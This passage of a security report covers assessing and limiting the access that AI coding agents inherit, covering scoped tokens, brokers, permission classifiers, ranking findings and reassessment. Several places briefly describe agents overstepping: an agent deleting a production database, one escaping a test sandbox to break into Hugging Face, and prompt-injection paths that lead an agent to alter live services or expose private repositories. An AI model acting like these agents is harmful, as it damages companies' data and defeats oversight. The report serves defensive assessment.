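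A new account for the agent starts with no access, so somebody has to decide what to add. The agent's access to the service is therefore granted rather than inherited, unless an administrator copies the developer's roles to save time. The company can also disable the agent's account without locking out the developer. However, an agent with its own account at the code host may still run under the developer's account on the laptop, where it can read the database password and use the browser sessions. If the agent serves several people, its access also needs to be limited, for each request, to what the person making it is allowed to do.

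According to *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), companies with many agents rarely give each one its own credential. The person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to issue credentials for the services it will use, so all of a company's agents end up sharing one. The shared credential may then show that an agent acted, but not which one.

A draft by Carleton, who works at Anthropic, sketches a way to avoid this. An administrator tells the service once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. The platform then signs a statement of each agent's identity, and the service accepts new agents without registering them. The service decides what each agent may do based on properties in the statement, such as the agent's group. Carleton describes the draft as exploratory, and many of its sections are placeholders. The draft leaves out agents that act on behalf of a user, so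 it would not cover the example laptop. It also has no signal for notifying a service that an agent has retired. The platform stops signing statements for the agent, which keeps its access until its last token expires.

### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange lets a company give an agent a fresh credential for each task or service. If the agent already has a token that represents the task, the exchange works like this:

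1. The agent's software sends the token to an authorisation server, naming the service it wants to use and the access it needs.
2. The server checks the token and the company's rules.
3. It issues a new token for that service, ideally with less access and a short life. In the standard's own example, the new token lasts one minute.
4. The agent presents the new token to the service, which rejects it after it expires.

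Under the standard, a token grants every requested type of access at every requested service, which can give an agent more access than it needs. Suppose an agent needs only to write to the code host and read the wiki. If the software requests read and write access to both services in one token, the token carries four rights, two more than the agent needs. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

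Exchanging a token normally leaves the original valid. If the agent can still use the developer's 40-repository token, adding even a perfectly scoped one-minute token doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. Cancelling the original doesn't necessarily cancel the new token, because the standard creates no lasting link between them. A short lifetime mainly limits how long a stolen token can be used. It does little against a mistake made while the token is valid. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted the database in nine seconds.

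### A broker that makes the request

Unlike a proxy that only hides the key, a broker can reduce the agent's reach, because it also refuses requests that nobody approved.

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a detailed design of this kind. An agent asks to perform an action, such as taking a test server out of service. A separate controller checks the request against the company's policy and issues a signed permission for that exact action, target and set of parameters. The agent presents the permission to a gateway, which holds the credential. The gateway confirms that the request still matches, marks the permission as used, and carries out the action. If the agent substitutes a production server for the test server, the gateway refuses. If the gateway's reply gets lost, the agent can't use the same permission to try again, because the action may already have taken effect.

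He and Yu made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 single-use permissions, 80 for each, and exactly one attempt per permission succeeded. They ran the tests on one machine with a simulated target, so the result is better evidence that the locking mechanism works than that the design would work in a company. When they deliberately gave the system a permissive policy, it authorised a harmful action, as it should have under that policy, because the broker enforces decisions but cannot correct bad ones.

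The design also depends on closing every other route to the target. He and Yu list direct connections, terminal credentials, remote sessions and inherited tokens among the routes a company must find and restrict. An assessor would need the same inventory as before, because one administrator's token forgotten in a file would let the agent bypass the gateway.

Ganesan's design, the Agent Authenticator, addresses all four failure classes. It is a separate program that uses the laptop's security hardware to store a different key for each service. A person uses a passkey, a sign-in key that replaces a password, to sign a mandate that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when the permission ends. For risky actions, the person approves the exact request, perhaps on a phone. The harness supplies the service's address from the live connection, so planted text can't cause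 the model to sign in to an attacker's site. The authenticator signs a record of every action it allows or refuses, which links the action to the agent and the person responsible. Edits to local files need no credential, so recording them depends on the harness.

Ganesan expects this design to block three of the five incidents and contain the other two, but has not built it. The prediction for Nx seems optimistic because it depends on the malware finding no credentials on the disk. A developer who adopted the authenticator for an agent might still keep ordinary tokens and passwords there for everything else.

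### The example laptop, from 44 to 1

With the sandbox in place, the agent on the example laptop can still reach 44 resources. The company now replaces the 40-repository token with one valid only for the repository with the bug. Changes to that repository don't trigger a deployment, and the new token can't create repositories or pipelines.

| Resource | No limits | Sandbox only | New token only | Both |
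|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Storage buckets | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Database | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mailbox and wiki | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Production services | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer database | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 44 | 16 | 1 |

The new token removes 43 resources from the agent's reach, and the sandbox removes the other 15. The agent can no longer reach the production services or the customer database because the only path to them began at one of the other 39 repositories. Its reach is now the same as its granted access.

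The credential helper must stop supplying the old token to the agent, or the total goes back to 44. The developer still needs access to the other repositories, so the company has to keep that token where the agent can't use it. If the new token still identifies the developer, the code host's log still won't distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's.

This result depends on where the bug is. If the bug were in the repository that deploys to production, a token for that repository alone would still give the agent a reach of 5: the repository, the three services and the customer database. Narrowing the token to a different repository would not help, because the agent's task is to change that code. The company would need the code host to require a second person's approval before deployment.

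Even with a reach of 1, the agent could damage the project's history or write a fix with a security flaw that a reviewer misses.

### Measuring permissions for each task

The token was easy to narrow because the developer's request concerned a single repository. A company with thousands of varied tasks would need software to work out what access each one requires. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested such a system on 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label listed the minimum permissions it needed from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

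The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The department's rules must allow it. A classifier, in this case a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, must predict from the task's description that the task needs the permission. The permission must also not complete a forbidden combination, such as both reading an uploaded file and making web requests.

Noyan gave each permission a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk. An agent with all 15 would score 31. On the 100 tasks kept back for testing, the checks had these effects:

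| Checks in force | Weighted access removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department rules | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department rules and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% overstates the system's performance because it counts denials of permissions that the system should have granted. A system that denied every request would score 100%. Adding the department rules to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points only because the rules removed permissions that two tasks needed. Still, the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% suggests that a person's role is a poor guide to what a single task requires.

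In practice, 23% of tasks would fail or stop to ask for more access. The test had only 100 tasks, so the true rate for similar tasks could plausibly be from about 16% to 32%. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a classifier used in a company should deny needed permissions to fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of the permissions it granted were necessary. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied needed permissions to 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model at the same settings. But it gave unnecessary permissions to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

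Banning certain combinations of access added nothing while the classifier was working. Noyan also examined the case where an attacker bypasses the classifier, leaving only the department rules and the bans. The bans then removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the weighted access in three departments, but also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both halves of the forbidden pair. The system had removed web access only because the department was also allowed to read databases or uploaded files. Noyan suggests blocking a combination only when an agent tries to use both parts, but has not tested this.

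The classifier also relies on the task description, so an attacker who can change the description can obtain more access. The 15 permissions cover types of access, not individual repositories, so even a perfect classifier would not have separated access to the repository with the bug from access to the other 39.

### The costs of narrower access

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone grants it access. For example, the developer's agent might trace the bug to a shared library in a second repository that its new token doesn't cover. The company can either refuse to extend the access, which makes the agent less useful, or let the agent ask for more.

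Each request for extra access takes someone's attention. If a developer gives an agent 20 tasks a day and 23% of them need extra access, the agent will make four or five requests a day. That is probably tolerable, and far fewer than if the agent asked about every command. But Noyan's tasks were invented, and real ones could require several extensions each. Ganesan's design limits approvals to listed actions and shows people exactly what they are signing, but Ganesan acknowledges that nobody has studied whether people would read these requests carefully. If people approve every request, requiring approval will do little to limit the agent's access.

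Developers may also avoid the restrictions by running a different agent under their own account, which on the example laptop would restore the reach to 59. Unapproved agents are already common, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports elsewhere that 54% of organisations have between 1 and 100 of them. That figure does not show that strict credentials drive people to unapproved tools, since employees may have started using them before there was an approved one. Still, it gives companies a reason to make the restricted agent pleasant to use and to check that the ordinary token no longer works from other agents.

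Many services can't issue a credential narrow enough for the task, and PocketOS's hosting provider may have been one of them. In Noyan's experiment, a single permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the weighted excess access because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier. Some services don't check credentials at all. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, 40.55% of which offered their tools without any authentication. If a service offers only broad permissions, a company can put a broker in front of it, create a separate account that holds less data, or not give the agent access.

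These costs may explain why companies put off the work. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence found that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure this. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, by contrast, 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary. The surveys asked different people different questions, and respondents may be more critical of agents in general than of their own. An assessor should ask for evidence even when a manager is confident that an agent's access is limited.

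### Unsolved problems in access control

Narrow credentials work best when the company knows in advance what a task needs, and two surveys of access control from November 2026 explain why this is hard with agents. Wei and Xiong argue that least privilege assumes a known set of permissions, whereas an agent determines what it needs by choosing a plan. For example, an agent writing a report from confidential records could process them on the company's machines or send them to an outside service. Even if it has only the permissions needed to use the outside service, it has too much access, because processing the records internally would have disclosed nothing. The company therefore has to limit which plans the agent can choose as well as the permissions for carrying them out.

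Restrictions also get lost between systems. In one of Wei and Xiong's examples, a company decides that an agent may send a particular summary to Alice. The agent's credential allows it to send email in general, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Both work correctly, but neither restricts the agent to that summary or to Alice. The same thing happens in a smaller way on the example laptop, where "fix this bug" becomes permission to change any file in the repository.

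Zhou and Zhang point out that a message may remain in a queue after someone withdraws approval for it, and that a second agent may continue a job after the first has changed its plan. Limiting each agent doesn't necessarily limit the task as a whole, either. If a company wants one licence but lets two agents make one purchase each, it may end up with two. A shared record of purchases could prevent this, but every service involved would have to use it.

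Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems and found none that covered all five parts of their proposed model: the original grant, the agent's plan, delegation to other agents, the movement of data, and changes over time. They propose defining an agent's authority by its effects, including what it reads, what it discloses and to whom, what it changes, and how much it spends. They prove that such a system would preserve restrictions under stated assumptions, including that every tool has an accurate description of its effects. They have not measured a working deployment, and these descriptions can easily go out of date, as with the read-only wiki tool that gained an editing function.

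Zhou and Zhang also want researchers who test agents to examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agents do. An agent that fixed the bug and ignored the other 39 repositories would pass a test of its behaviour, even if its token still gave it access to all 40.

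## Rating, reporting and repeating the assessment

An assessor who has mapped an agent's reach and tested its limits still has to persuade people to change something. They can't tell what to fix from a list of 59 resources, so the main part of her report is a set of findings, each describing one way the agent could cause harm and what would prevent it.

### What a finding contains

This is a finding for the example laptop as it was before the company added a sandbox and a narrower token:

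| Part | The agent can change live services without review |
|---|---|
| Driver | An outsider's text in a repository. An unclear request from the developer could have the same effect |
| Inherited access | The developer's code-hosting token, which allows changes to 40 repositories. The task needs 1 |
| Path | Token, deployment repository, pipeline, 3 production services, key in one service's configuration, customer database |
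| Effect | The agent could alter the live services and copy the customer database before anyone had to make a decision |
| Limit | Missing. The code host accepts changes to this repository without a second person's approval |
| Evidence | The token's permissions at the code host and the pipeline's settings, both with dates. A copy of the pipeline deployed a test change to a test server |
| Owner | The head of the team that runs the production services |
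| Remedy | Require a second person's approval, under a rule that the developer's account cannot edit. Give the agent a token for the one repository it needs |
| Closed when | A test change from the developer's account waits for approval, and the agent's token fails on the other 39 repositories |

The path lists every step so that a reader who doubts the finding can say which step would fail. The assessor tested the path on a copy of the repository because any change to the real one would have gone straight to customers.

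The owner is the person who can have the limit put in place. The developer started the agent but cannot change the code host's rules, so a finding addressed to the developer would probably not lead to a fix. If someone had approved the agent's access, the finding would also name that person and the reason for the approval, since the remedy might be to reverse it.

The assessor covers four resources in one finding here because the same missing rule exposes all of them. If she wrote a separate finding for each of the 58 resources the task doesn't need, readers would have trouble seeing that adding one rule would protect the four most important.

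A finding stays open even if the agent refused the planted instruction during testing. The refusal reflects well on the model, but the limit is still missing.

### How to rank findings

OpenAI tells security chiefs to rank agents by what they can affect, which actions they can complete without another decision, and how hard the effects are to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An assessor can rate findings by much the same criteria.

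Suppose the database on the example laptop holds test data with a nightly backup, and the 12 storage buckets hold build files that the company can regenerate. The assessor might rank her findings like this:

| Rank | Finding | Resources | Worst effect | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deployment path | 4 | A stranger obtains the customer database | No |
| 2 | Mailbox and wiki sessions | 2 | Private correspondence leaves the company | No |
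| 3 | Other repositories | 39 | Source code leaves the company | No |
| 4 | Database password | 1 | The agent deletes the test data | Yes, from the backup |
| 5 | Cloud sign-in | 12 | The agent deletes the build files | Yes, by building them again |

Reversibility separates the first three findings from the last two, and sensitivity determines the order of the first three. The agent could cause any of these effects without further approval, so the need for approval doesn't yet affect the ranking. If the company required approval for deployments, the first finding would probably drop below the mailbox finding, because an attacker would also need a reviewer to miss the harmful code.

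A raw count of resources would put the repositories first, the build files second and the customer database third. It would also rank the wrong repair higher, because the sandbox removes 15 resources from the agent's reach and the approval rule restricts only the 4 most important. The company could even lower the count by 11, without protecting anything, by moving the files from all 12 buckets into one. The count is still an easy way to notice changes on the same laptop if the assessor always counts the same way.

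Scores that add up several factors can go wrong too. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system for shops that adjusts the risk level of an agent's action. The level rises by one if the action cannot be undone and by one if it affects more than ten items. It falls by one if the action affects a single item and by one more if it stays within the agent's own shop. Under these rules, permanently deleting one item in the agent's own shop is rated one level below its starting level, even if that item is the shop's only customer database. An assessor should therefore not lower the rating of an irreversible action just because it affects few items.

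Likelihood is the hardest factor to use, because nobody has reliable rates for most of these events. A ranking without it could send money towards far-fetched disasters, but requiring a credible driver and a tested path for every finding removes most of those. Among findings with similar effects, the assessor can then give priority to the one with more exposure, such as one involving an agent that reads strangers' comments every day.

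### Whether two assessors would agree

Two assessors might rank the same findings differently, or one might miss a credential that the other finds. No published study seems to have tested whether assessors working separately on the same machine list the same inherited access, though a few have tested narrower kinds of agreement.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used fixed copies of two systems to rate the strength of their security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60.0%) and were within one level in 29 (96.7%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 with one standard weighting and 0.73 with another that penalizes small differences less. These figures are rough because they come from only 30 cases across two systems.

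The disagreements are more informative than the scores. The assessors disagreed mostly where written documentation described a control but they had no separate evidence of it. For example, a project's documents might describe vulnerability scans although nothing in its build pipeline enforced them. The assessors had trouble telling stated limits from enforced ones. They gave the lower score in ambiguous cases, and an assessor of agents can do the same by treating every limit as only stated until she has seen it work.

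Agreement was much higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which examines a protocol for payments by agents. Eight people from universities and industry scored threats to the protocol with AIVSS, a system that combines 11 standard measures of software flaws with ten further factors. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%) matched an earlier rater's. But the researchers gave each person 15 threats from a list of 25 and specified which system design to assume for each. Everyone had also practised on two examples. The percentages include agreement by chance, which would be high if most threats fell into one band. The study suggests that trained people can score known threats consistently, but it does not test whether they would have found the same threats, which is probably the harder part of assessing a laptop.

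Language models can also do the rating. *AgentStripes* (2026) uses them to judge how mature an agent's safeguards are, and checks the ratings across repeated runs and different models. If agreement on a capability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, falls below 0.667, the method reports that rating as experimental. An assessor can also run the agent in a test environment, which may lower a rating that does not hold up or raise one that was too low because a judge missed something in the code. This test matters because judges can agree and still be wrong. For example, Kapner and colleagues' scanner and the program they wrote to check it agreed about `find` because both contained the same mistake.

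A company can estimate how much its own assessors miss by having two of them search the same machines separately. Suppose the first finds 60 credentials, the second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second assessor found two thirds of the first one's credentials, so her 50 may be about two thirds of the total:

60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together the two assessors found 70 credentials, so about five are probably still missing. The number missing is likely to be higher, because both assessors will tend to miss credentials that are hard for anyone to find.

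There also seems to be no published evidence that assessments predict incidents. A company could start collecting some by checking, after each incident, whether the latest report listed the path that led to it. It would have to interpret the results carefully, because closing a reported path prevents incidents through that path, which could make a correct finding look like a false alarm.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

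The best-known guidance, published by six agencies in May 2026, gives assessors only partial help with inherited access. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate writes mainly about the privileges that organisations assign to agents. It names "unintended role inheritance" as one way an agent can get too much access. It recommends keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and auditing for changes in privileges, but it does not ask anyone to list what an agent inherits from an employee's machine. The agencies also recommend refusing access to any agent missing from the registry, but the code host in the example could not do this because it cannot tell the agent from the developer.

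In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at initial deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

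The agent's access in this scenario is granted, so a list of only the agent's inherited access might have missed the problem. A low-risk tool inherited the ability to approve payments from the agent, although nobody had decided that it should have that ability. An assessor should therefore also ask what each connected tool inherits.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which describes what companies and other organisations told the government about agent security. It sets no requirements for assessors. Commenters widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), an independent review of the more than 80 substantive comments, found that the most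 common requests included least privilege, identities and narrow credentials for agents, and a standard depth of assessment. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Assessors should therefore describe an effect in plain words, since a reporting form that offers only "unauthorised access" may have no place for it.

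OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, comes closer to the subject in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The third risk on the list is "Identity and Privilege Abuse", summarised as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. The slides *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) define it more broadly as what happens "when an agent inherits more authority than it should have". In their example, a coding assistant hands a task to a less privileged agent and leaks its powerful GitHub token in the process. An attacker then persuades the second agent to use the token to make a private repository public. The protective measures in the slides include narrow tools and tokens tied to a workflow, but not an inventory of the access an agent has inherited.

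OpenAI's checklist starts with an inventory of agents and what each can reach. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI asks which credentials become reachable. A complete answer would include inherited access, but OpenAI does not ask companies to mark which access somebody chose to give the agent. A company that filled in the inventory from its approval records would leave out the mailbox, the storage buckets and the forgotten password.

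| Guidance | What it is | Does it ask for a list of inherited access? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Recommendations | No. It concentrates on assigned privileges |
| NIST AI 800-5, by Riggs and colleagues | A summary of public comments | No. It sets no requirements |
| OWASP Top 10 | A list of risks | It covers inherited authority as a risk, but the measures in Sotiropoulos's slides include no such list |
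| OpenAI checklist | First steps for security chiefs | Only as part of everything the agent can reach |

According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI03 Explained*, the company's auditors check what privileges each MCP server and connected tool inherits from its host, and whether the operator knows about them. Zealynx sells the audit and gives no results, but the check is a good one. An assessor could add it to OpenAI's inventory as two columns, one for whether access is inherited or granted and one for the decision behind it.

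Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a NIST standard, even a voluntary one, to become a benchmark for negligence lawsuits, government purchasing and insurance. If the eventual standard covered only assigned privileges, a company could meet it without searching a developer's laptop.

Security leaders also want better methods. *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranks permission frameworks for agents third in importance and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems seventh. More than 20 people from industry, government and other fields contributed to the rankings. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, and they disclose that the company could benefit from the recommendations.

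### Why results go out of date

An assessment describes a machine at one moment. If the developer signs in to another cloud account the next day, the agent can use that account too, and the report is incomplete. Sotiropoulos warns companies not to treat assurance as "one and done".

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for a change in what a deployed agent is able or allowed to do. It proposes keeping a versioned record of each agent's tools, credentials, memory and approvals, so that software can compare versions before the company deploys an update. The comparison would flag changes such as a new destructive tool, a credential with wider scope, more autonomy or disabled logging.

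That would catch many changes to the agent, but the agent's reach can also grow without any change to the agent. Suppose another team adds a pipeline to one of the 40 repositories. The developer's token and the agent's settings stay the same, but the agent can now change another live service. To notice this, the company also has to monitor the resources further along the path.

OpenAI recommends another review when an agent gains new tools, data access, autonomy or a new place to run. For an agent that inherits an employee's access, the list of triggers should be longer:

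| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A tool is new or gains an action | The wiki server can now edit pages | Tests of that tool, and the reach calculation |
| A new sign-in or credential | The developer connects a second cloud account | The query to that service, and the reach calculation |
| A change of role | The developer joins another team and gets access to its repositories | The list of access and the decision behind each entry |
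| A change further along a path | A repository gets a new pipeline | The reach calculation |
| More autonomy or a weaker limit | The developer turns off approval prompts | Tests of the enforced limits |
| A new model or harness version | An update changes the meaning of a setting | Tests of the enforced limits |
| Disuse | Nobody has run the agent for 60 days | The decision to keep the agent and its credentials |

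A new model belongs on the list of reasons to repeat the assessment, because an agent that can find unknown flaws may be able to reach more than a map of known access shows. OpenAI learned this in July 2026, when an agent escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the incident.

An agent that falls out of use is easy to overlook because no event marks the change. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security vendor Arrakis, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180, but they kept their credentials and connections. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned web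 request from outside the company, and 19% of all the agents used keys or tokens that never expired. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that nobody removes these agents because in most companies nobody owns them.

Arrakis sells security for agents, and its customers may not be typical. The 60-day figure probably includes some agents that run once a quarter and are not abandoned. The 180-day figure is more convincing, since a quarterly agent would have run by then. These agents also differ from the one on the example laptop, which has no web address that a stranger could use to start it. But malicious software can start an unused coding agent, as the infected Nx packages did.

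A forgotten agent's tokens stay valid after the agent is uninstalled, until they expire or someone revokes them at the service that issued them. The company should therefore revoke any credentials created for the agent first, then remove the program and its saved sessions. Credentials the agent inherited from the developer need more care, because the developer may still be using them.

No list of triggers for reassessment will be complete, so the company also needs a fixed schedule. A credential scan takes little effort and could run every week. Tracing paths and testing limits takes much longer, so the company might repeat it every few months for agents that can cause irreversible harm and once a year for the rest. Every finding should include the date of its evidence, so a manager who reads the report in June can see that nobody has checked the deployment pipeline since January.
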